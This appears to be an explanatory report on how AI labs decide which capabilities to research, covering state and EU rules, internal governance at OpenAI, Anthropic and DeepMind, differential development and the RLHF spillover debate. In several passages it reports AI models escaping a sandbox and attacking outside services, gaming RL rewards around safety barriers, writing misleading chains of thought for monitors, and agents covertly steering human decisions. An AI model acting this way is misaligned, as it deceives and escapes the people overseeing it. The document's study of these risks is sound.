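# Choosing which AI capabilities to research: a safety decision made inside AI labs

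## Research choices inside AI labs and the rules that do not reach them

AI companies make safety decisions when they decide whether to release a finished model, to whom, and with what safeguards. They also make them much earlier, when they choose research directions. At that stage they decide which abilities to develop, which training methods to use, and how many people and how much computing power to give each line of work. These choices affect how dangerous later systems are and how easily people can oversee them, but almost no law dictates these choices.

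Suppose a lab will have some compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models) free next quarter. One team hopes to use it to train agents that can work for days without help. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, over many steps towards a goal. Another team wants to build tools that watch agents at work and raise an alarm when one breaks a rule. Nothing launches when the managers decide, and probably nobody outside the company hears about it. A year later, though, the lab will have stronger agents with little supervision, weaker agents with better supervision, or some mixture, depending on how the managers split the compute.

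When deciding whether to release a model, a lab can test it, restrict access to it or keep it back. There is nothing to test yet when the lab decides which research gets compute, so people have to guess what the work will yield. A method that succeeds may go into every later model as well as the next one. Models can also be dangerous before release. The US think tank IFP recounts in a report on automated AI research that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment they were running in, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

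Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it, including how carefully they train a model and how well they can see what it is doing. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so his argument also serves to justify building such systems at all. But one can doubt that justification and still accept that different ways of building AI carry different risks.

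### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. To build one, a company starts with pretraining, in which it feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. The company then applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The model gets better at what the tasks require, such as solving short puzzles or, if the tasks are week-long software projects, working alone for a long time.

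RL also shapes how a model reasons. Many current models write out working notes, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers read these notes, or have another model read them, for signs that an agent is cheating or planning something it should not do. Monitorability is how well overseers can tell what a model is doing and why. The training method can improve or worsen monitorability, so choosing a method is a safety decision even when the options produce equally capable models.

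Staff test the model during and after training to measure its capabilities, meaning the tasks it can complete, and to look for dangerous ones. Employees then usually use the model themselves before the company releases it to customers.

Internal use deserves more attention than its place in the sequence suggests, because some of the employees using a model are building the next one. They use the current model to write code, run experiments and find bugs. A lab can therefore release nothing and still move towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems increasingly drive the development of their own successors.

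OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the steps a new idea goes through. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and only then put the winning idea into a core training run. Most ideas are presumably dropped before that point, and at each step someone has to decide whether a partly proven idea gets more compute.

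### Where priorities get set

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to list everything that such work consists of. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes more than sixty tasks in six categories, on the model of the US government's database of occupations. The categories are:

- decide what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources;
- design research ideas and engineering specifications;
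- build code and datasets;
- run training, tests and hardware;
- analyze experiments and models;
- communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, recur at every stage and others fit none. It compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming, and presents it as a first attempt. The list still shows where choices happen better than the sequence from pretraining to release does, because that sequence leaves out decision-making entirely.

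In the example of the longer-running agents, managers grant the compute in the decide phase. Researchers then settle what counts as a long task and how to score attempts, engineers build the practice environments, and others run the training and watch for faults. During analysis, the team checks whether its agents now finish longer tasks and whether they misbehave in new ways. It reports the findings to the people who control the budget, and the cycle starts again when they decide whether to scale up the method.

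Labs formally set priorities in the first phase, but they make smaller decisions of the same kind in the others. A researcher who picks a scoring rule may decide whether training favours readable reasoning, without anyone having raised the question with management. A team that counts only completed tasks will report success and may not notice that its agents have become harder to follow. Any rule aimed at research priorities would have to account for these smaller decisions. They may be harder to trace than an allocation meeting, which might have minutes, because a scoring rule is only a few lines in a code repository.

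AI agents so far decide little about what to research. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into phases defined by Epoch AI and found that high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. The company says people still set its research priorities.

### What the existing rules attach to

Laws and regulations barely cover how AI labs decide which capabilities to research. They take effect when a model exceeds a certain size or has a dangerous capability, when a company uses a model heavily internally, when an accident happens, or when a report is due.

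California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a good example of this pattern. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later RL. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of certain kinds kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally".

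A company could put all its spare compute into longer-running agents and still comply with these rules, provided it assessed the resulting model and followed its framework, for which it sets its own thresholds. A trial of a new training method on a small model stays below the rules' compute threshold, even if the method is later used to train a very large one.

The rules can reach research only through a company's own promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. If that framework included a promise not to train agents beyond a certain level of autonomy until certain monitoring tools worked, for example, the promise would become a legal duty. The company could later drop the promise, as long as it published the new version of the framework and a justification within 30 days.

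SB 53 comes closest to governing research in its rules on the internal use of models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Their frameworks must address the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such a report might reveal that a research choice had gone badly, but only after the fact, and California's public records law exempts it from disclosure.

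New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely tracks the Californian law. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the largest developers must implement, publish and follow frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that they have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act also gives New York's financial regulator broad power to write rules, so the requirements may become more specific without another vote.

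The European Union's rules reach further into development than either state's. The EU's AI Act binds providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can comply by following a code of practice or in another way, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains. Companies that sign the code take on duties that begin well before release. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), they must run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define by measures such as training compute or stage of development. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They must also reassess their framework if they have reason to think that a material change in how they develop models will lead to unacceptable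 risk, and each reassessment must cover the next 12 months of development.

That last duty is the closest current regulation comes to a rule about research directions. A lab planning to switch to a model design whose reasoning nobody could read might well have to reassess its framework first. But the lab itself judges whether the change is material and whether it can foresee the harm.

The code also has signatories decide whether to proceed with a model's development, release and use based on whether its risks are acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists this measure alongside the frameworks of five companies. The measure is a check on continuing with a given model, but it does not rank one line of research against another. A company that found its next model's risks acceptable could still use its compute however it liked.

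Monitorability is relevant to two parts of the code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning is on the list of possible safeguards, which makes it optional. Signatories must also file a Model Report with the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) was written after researchers voiced concern about how little of its reasoning OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to put into words. It presents the Model Report as the place in the European rules for what some forty researchers had asked of developers in 2025, which was to test monitorability and report the results. The report covers evaluations and safeguards and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would help an outsider check a company's tests. But as TNW observes,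 inputs and outputs are all that is left when a model stops reasoning in text, and the report is due long after the company has chosen the design.

Much of this law relies on company safety frameworks, which also mostly apply according to a model's capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have hacking abilities its framework classes as critical. The framework changed how the research was done, but only once there was a model with a worrying test result. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, regulators are beginning to agree that companies should implement and publish such frameworks. If so, more rules will miss the research choices made before a model produces such a result.

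Federal policymakers are acting, but they focus mostly on finished models. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Of the three main proposals in Congress, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would let a federal body impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In California, SB 27, introduced on 7 December, would limit the share of compute that goes to AI research and set minimum spending on safety, according to the reading in *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Either the SAFE AI Act or SB 27 would affect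 a lab's decision about how to use spare compute, but neither is law.

### Why a rule struggles to name a research direction

Political will alone would not close the gap, because a legislator who wanted to restrict a dangerous line of research would first have to describe it, and the method may not exist yet. A statute written in 2022 could hardly have named the reinforcement learning on long chains of thought that produced the reasoning models of 2024 and after. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems may make progress by routes unlike current human research, which its list of tasks would not capture.

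Even the definition of a frontier model needs regular review, which SB 53 has a state department do every year. The department considers whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of computing operations meets these criteria fairly well. A category such as "research into longer-running agents" meets them poorly, because work that helps a model make fewer errors on short tasks also lets it keep working for longer on long ones, and a company could truthfully describe that work either way.

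Secrecy makes research choices harder to regulate. Research plans are among a lab's most valuable trade secrets, and publishing some of them would create security risks. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents on either ground. The European code keeps what companies send to the AI Office confidential and allows their plans to change. A regulator may therefore first learn of a research direction when the resulting product is ready or when something goes wrong.

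Another difficulty is that one method can serve several ends. OpenAI defends its work on automated AI research partly by arguing that an automated researcher can also do safety research. The monitoring team in the opening example has the reverse problem, because its tool must be fairly capable itself to follow what a highly capable agent is doing. Banning a method would also block its protective uses, while exempting safety work would encourage every project to call itself safety work.

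In a letter of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. The think tank IFP, in trying to interpret the letter, leaves open whether a rule should cover activities above a certain speed or those aimed at particular capabilities. It proposes using careful analysis to set thresholds for the riskiest activities, and giving companies that cross one incentives to move compute and staff into safety research or into spreading the uses of existing AI. It also wants any such policy to avoid penalising the more cautious companies and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could later misuse. Both concerns are fair reasons not to rush new rules.

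The SAFE AI Act draft avoids having to name specific methods by regulating quantities. A limit on how fast capabilities grow, or on how much compute goes into development, applies to any method a lab uses, including one that nobody has invented yet. But such limits are blunt, so a cap on development compute would restrict the team building monitoring tools as well as the team training agents, unless the rule treated their work differently.

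## Who sets research priorities inside a lab

Little law guides this choice, so a lab decides for itself whether spare compute goes to longer-running agents or to tools that monitor them. Senior leaders divide compute between research and products, a chief scientist and other research leads divide the research portion, and team leads and individual researchers decide which experiments to run. Safety committees can demand safeguards or hold back a model, but according to the documents companies have published, they do not choose between lines of research.

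### Who hands out the compute

OpenAI has given the most detail about who sets its research priorities. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in an October 2025 interview that senior leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, decided how to split compute between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share. A small team handled daily changes, moving chips from projects that were winding down to others. Brockman made the process sound painful, because nearly every team that asks for chips has a good case.

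Leaders can only choose among ideas that somebody has already made look promising. For example, in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which are now central to the whole industry.

Researchers also have some discretion over compute they already hold. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, staff told the company they were finding other uses for the chips. People well below the leadership therefore seem to make some of the allocation decisions.

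A company's board can influence research by replacing the chief executive, but this is a crude method and may not work. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

### What safety committees can stop

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, gives committees power over models rather than over research plans. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. When Delaware's attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the terms also gave that committee the power to halt releases that the framework would allow.

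Most of this concerns deployment. But if a model reaches Critical, the framework's highest level of dangerous capability, during development, OpenAI must put safeguards in place at that stage, even if it never plans to release the model. Unlike OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, the framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it could apply to an experimental model too small to be covered by the law. However, the Safety Advisory Group has no role in deciding whether the company should try to develop a dangerous capability.

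OpenAI has since proposed an earlier check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that AI developers cannot yet match that rigour. Such a rule would let reviewers stop a run, but only after the company had chosen the method and built the training environments.

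Anthropic's written policy has gone further. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, required a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant decisions about both training and deployment. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. One could object that Kaplan was signing off on research he also led, though a safety officer without standing among researchers might find it hard to stop a training run. The officer's approval rested on assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards, so it applied to particular models and not to the research agenda.

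Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it designed to elect a majority of the board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. The trust could affect research through the directors it picks, but outsiders cannot see whether it has. Anthropic does not appear to have published an account like Brockman's of who divides its compute among research teams.

Google DeepMind says its Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams involved. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks from very advanced AI and recommends safety measures. There seems to be no public record of either council turning down a line of research, so it is hard to tell how much influence their advice has.

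Google DeepMind also belongs to a much larger company, which supplies its chips. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Executives outside the lab presumably still set its overall budget. How the lab's leaders divide that budget is not public.

### Why OpenAI chose self-improvement

Pachocki's essay is the clearest first-hand explanation of why a lab pursues one capability ahead of others. He traces OpenAI's approach to about 2017, when several of its projects kept improving as researchers gave them more compute. The company sought much more compute than it had planned to use and concentrated on a few directions that benefited most from it. Its leaders believed this was necessary to stay at the frontier and influence how advanced AI affects the world.

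OpenAI's chief scientist now applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement (RSI). He writes that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". But he does not think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate this research, at least in the short term.

This position is consistent. If rivals will automate their research anyway, a lab that abstains may lose its influence without making anyone safer. Pachocki also thinks powerful, aligned AI is needed to secure critical computer systems and protect against rogue agents. He considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

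However, the argument assumes that RSI is the only route to the frontier and that rivals would carry on if OpenAI slowed down. Outsiders can't easily check either assumption, and Pachocki expects the first to hold partly because of internal results. Every leading lab can reason this way about the others, and each lab that acts on this reasoning gives its rivals more evidence for it. Pachocki warns against letting the need for defences excuse recklessness. He also doubts that any lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wants governments to coordinate.

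Choosing RSI has meant giving other work less attention. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more focus, but it does not prioritise this because RSI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards.) The low priority evidently did not keep the models weak at mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that two days after the essay appeared, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

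Pachocki lists three goals, which he says he and Altman had recently outlined together:

- get through the next period of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop;
- deliver the scientific progress and economic growth that very intelligent machines make possible;
- give everyone a personal AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

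Pachocki calls the first goal by far the most urgent. It combines a powerful new capability with the research meant to keep that capability safe. He gives no figures for how OpenAI divides compute between the two, and a company could truthfully claim to be pursuing this goal while devoting nearly all of its compute to the capability.

### The pledge of 20% for superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the same period. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike.

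The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20, which would be only 2% of the company's total if the total later grew to 1,000. The wording also did not make clear whether the team would get its share early or in instalments. Spread evenly over four years, the share would have been 5 units a year.

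Even so, the team reportedly did not get the compute it had been promised. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later, *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Altman replied to Leike's posts that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

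Most of *Fortune*'s sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But Leike complained publicly about compute, and OpenAI released no figures to show that it had kept the promise.

The team had a public promise and a chief scientist as one of its leaders, but it did not control a budget. It had to ask for chips from people who also had products to launch. Sutskever's position had weakened because he had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost his board seat when Altman returned. The reasoning research that began with RLSlow in the same summer as the pledge had no public promise, yet OpenAI turned it into a product, o1-preview, within about fifteen months. Leaders can give compute to a project they want to succeed, but a project they want less needs firmer protection, such as a fixed quantity of chips, a delivery schedule, and a named person who can use the allocation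 without asking again.

There is a reasonable case against reserving compute this way, but it would have been a reason to revise the pledge openly, which OpenAI does not seem to have done. Pachocki argues that concrete progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general AI progress. For example, researchers could monitor a model's chain of thought only because they had built reasoning models. If he is right, a fixed share for safety could leave out some of the most useful work. The Superalignment team may also have been unable to make good use of 20%.

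Outsiders still struggle to check such commitments. In autumn 2026, the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The plan included verifying how much compute the company devoted to safety, but Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that this check was dropped from the assessment partway through.

### What employees can change

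Researchers who disagree with their company's direction can argue internally, speak publicly, refuse to do the work or leave. Jacob Coxon left on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show whether he was right about the risk.

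Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The two still disagreed about whether to keep building. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, whereas Coxon thought it was acting irresponsibly.

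PBS reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. There is no public sign that Anthropic moved compute or dropped a line of research in response.

Employees have had more visible success in influencing their companies' politics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes this influence to how hard the best researchers are to replace, which has earned some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Brockman also scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI, however, says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its technology.

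None of these examples involves a research budget. Even the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development went to the US government, not to the signatories' own managers. OpenAI also showed in October that its tolerance had limits when it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

By November the disagreement extended to research itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

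The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that more capable models get better at gaming their RL rewards, including by getting around safety barriers. The second is that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading chains of thought for the people monitoring them. One researcher feared that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

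Employees were debating two remedies. One was to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only inside the company. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the company could still use the models to help build their successors. The other was to stop training new models, which would change the research itself. Mills does not report how many people favoured each remedy or whether executives were seriously considering either, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

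In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson argued that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. This is a small example of a company changing its schedule for safety before a model existed, though the delay did not change the direction of the work. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

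### How much AI agents already decide

OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the tokens (small chunks of text) that its agents produce. This suggests that people still choose the company's research directions, but agents could have considerable influence over plans while producing very little planning text. A proposal to change a model's design might take one page, while the code to test it takes thousands of lines.

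Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents. They look separately at doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it, and find that companies have delegated decisions least. They distinguish direction-setting (choosing the questions and experiments) from authorization (approving steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large pretraining run). Senior people, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make the major go/no-go decisions.

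Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. An agent leads when it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the results. Anthropic also reports that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research it measured. Pistillo and colleagues take the estimate to mean that companies are increasingly handing important high-level decisions to agents, but Anthropic's definition supports a more modest conclusion, that agents are taking on larger pieces of research under human supervision.

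Still, an agent given only a general request has to make many choices, and some may be small research decisions that never reach management. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the overall direction. Company-wide averages could also hide a few lines of research in which agents already lead every task.

People may keep the right to decide but lose much of their influence over the outcome. Anthropic researchers tested this in a trial where they covertly assigned each participant's AI agent to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. An agent could similarly influence a research director who picks projects from its list, particularly if it also summarised the evidence for each one. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent in this role could steer a company towards the model designs that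 are hardest to monitor.

Companies also have a reason to delegate more decisions to AI agents. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As agents get faster, each decision left to a person holds up more work.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose how much compute agents can allocate to experiments without asking permission, and which decisions only people may authorize. They also suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals with the agents' real ones and counting how often the people in charge reject them. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but it has not yet said which ones.

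## Estimating what a research direction will do to risk

Suppose a team asks a research lead for compute to widen its RL training. Its agents have so far practised on coding tasks, and the team wants to add hundreds of other kinds of office work, from bookkeeping to legal research, so that the agents cope better with unfamiliar jobs. Before saying yes, the lead could estimate the effect on risk by writing down answers to five questions:

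- What will the models be able to do that they can't do now? The answer should name tasks, such as finishing half of a set of jobs from occupations that the training left out.
- What protective work will this make possible, and which team will do it?
- Will people find it easier or harder to tell what the models are doing and why?
- How will the capability, or the method behind it, spread to the lab's other models, to customers and to rivals?
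- What result would make the lab stop, and who will check for it?

Each answer should compare the world with the project to the world without it, including what rivals would do anyway. The team will probably find it easy to name the new capability, since that is the reason for the project, but it may overestimate how much the project will help protective work. For example, agents that can handle unfamiliar jobs could also look for security flaws in the company's own systems. That counts as a benefit only if some team has the people and compute to use the agents this way.

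Methods usually spread more easily than models. A lab can secure a model's weights, but the idea of training on more varied tasks can be explained in a sentence, and anyone who changes jobs takes it with them. The effect on oversight is the hardest to estimate, since varied training might change why a model behaves well without changing how it behaves in tests. The project lead should decide before the run starts when it will stop, because a team that has used half its compute will find reasons to use the rest.

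### Which comes first, the danger or the safeguard

Even with good answers, the lead still has to weigh a new danger against a new protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to do this in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack.

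Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments, research funders and companies in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They suggest advancing safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, and defensive technologies, which protect society from it. They also suggest advancing substitutes that do the same job with less risk, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels. An AI lab might work on training that keeps agents within their instructions, software that patches security holes before attackers find them, or a model design that is easier to oversee. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the principle only works if people can foresee which technologies will matter and can influence when those technologies arrive. They think both are sometimes possible.

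Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months and the safeguard against it in 30, which leaves the world exposed for 6 months. A lab is considering two projects, each of which would speed up both the capability and the safeguard.

| | Danger arrives (month) | Safeguard arrives (month) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Project A | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Project B | 18 | 26 | 8 |

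If a project brings the danger forward by *d* months and the safeguard by *s* months, the new gap is 6 − (*s* − *d*) months. Project A brings the danger forward by 6 months and the safeguard by 10, so the gap falls to 2 months. Project B also brings the danger forward by 6 months but the safeguard by only 4, so the gap grows to 8 months. A project helps if it brings the safeguard forward by more months than the danger.

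This rule doesn't account for how soon the danger arrives. Project A brings the danger six months closer, and in that time governments could have passed laws, hospitals could have updated their computers, and other researchers could have built safeguards that the lab did not count. A project that only sped up the safeguard by 2 months would leave a gap of 4 months, twice as long as with Project A, but the danger would still arrive in month 24. Which project is better depends on what people would do with the extra six months.

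The rule also counts every month of exposure equally, although two months unprotected from a very severe danger may be worse than eight months unprotected from a mild one. A safeguard protects nobody until people install it, so the date that matters is when enough people have installed it.

Small errors can also reverse the conclusion. If Project A speeds up the safeguard by 5 months instead of 10, the safeguard arrives in month 25 and the gap grows to 7 months, which is worse than doing nothing. A lead should therefore ask for a range of dates and get a second estimate from someone outside the team.

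A lab could also close the gap by delaying the dangerous work. In the example, a six-month delay would be enough, provided no rival did the work in the meantime.

### The dispute over human feedback

Labs struggle to estimate the two speed-ups separately because the same work often produces both. Capability spillover is a gain in general ability from work meant to improve safety. The best-known dispute about it concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

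In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then use its predictions as the score in RL. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that this could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. The method seemed useful for safety because people can often recognise what they want from a machine even when they can't specify it in code.

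RLHF also turned out to be very good for business. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. ChatGPT, launched that November, used the same method. Pachocki, who sees progress on alignment and on AI generally as intertwined, calls RLHF "key to training early AI assistants".

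Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that training a model on people's judgements was the simplest plausible approach to alignment, so researchers had to get it working before they could study its failures and move on to harder problems, such as judging work that people can't evaluate without help. He thought the effect on capabilities was fairly small, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that keeping models clumsy would lead people to underestimate them for longer, which could make later progress more abrupt.

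Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that techniques for aligning and inspecting models also help companies turn them into products. Ellen added that research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them, and that a visible safety effort helps a lab recruit idealistic staff and lobby politicians.

Others have questioned how much protection RLHF provides. Stephen Casper and colleagues listed its weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). One is that people make mistakes when they judge outputs, so a model can learn to produce wrong answers that look right to them.

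In terms of the months example, Christiano thought that RLHF sped up the danger a little and the safeguard more, while Ellen's argument implies the reverse for much of the safety work in labs. Nobody can settle this by observing a world without RLHF. Christiano's point that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway reduces the benefit credited to the research as well as the harm, because any safety benefit would also have arrived anyway. The research still gave people a head start on studying RLHF's failures, which is a real benefit but hard to express in months.

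A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, replied to Ellen that working in labs can be the best step for some people, even in roles outside safety. Ellen quotes the organisation's view that the distinction between capabilities and safety research is "extremely fuzzy" and that it is hard to predict which work will help safety. 80,000 Hours concluded that advancing some capabilities faster may reduce risk. But if people are bad at predicting which work will help, a lab should also be wary of a team's promise that its capability project will improve safety later.

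### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurements. Safetywashing is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress, and they set out to find which safety benchmarks (standard tests of models) allow it.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it to measure general capability. They then ranked the models by general capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation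 of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
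| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

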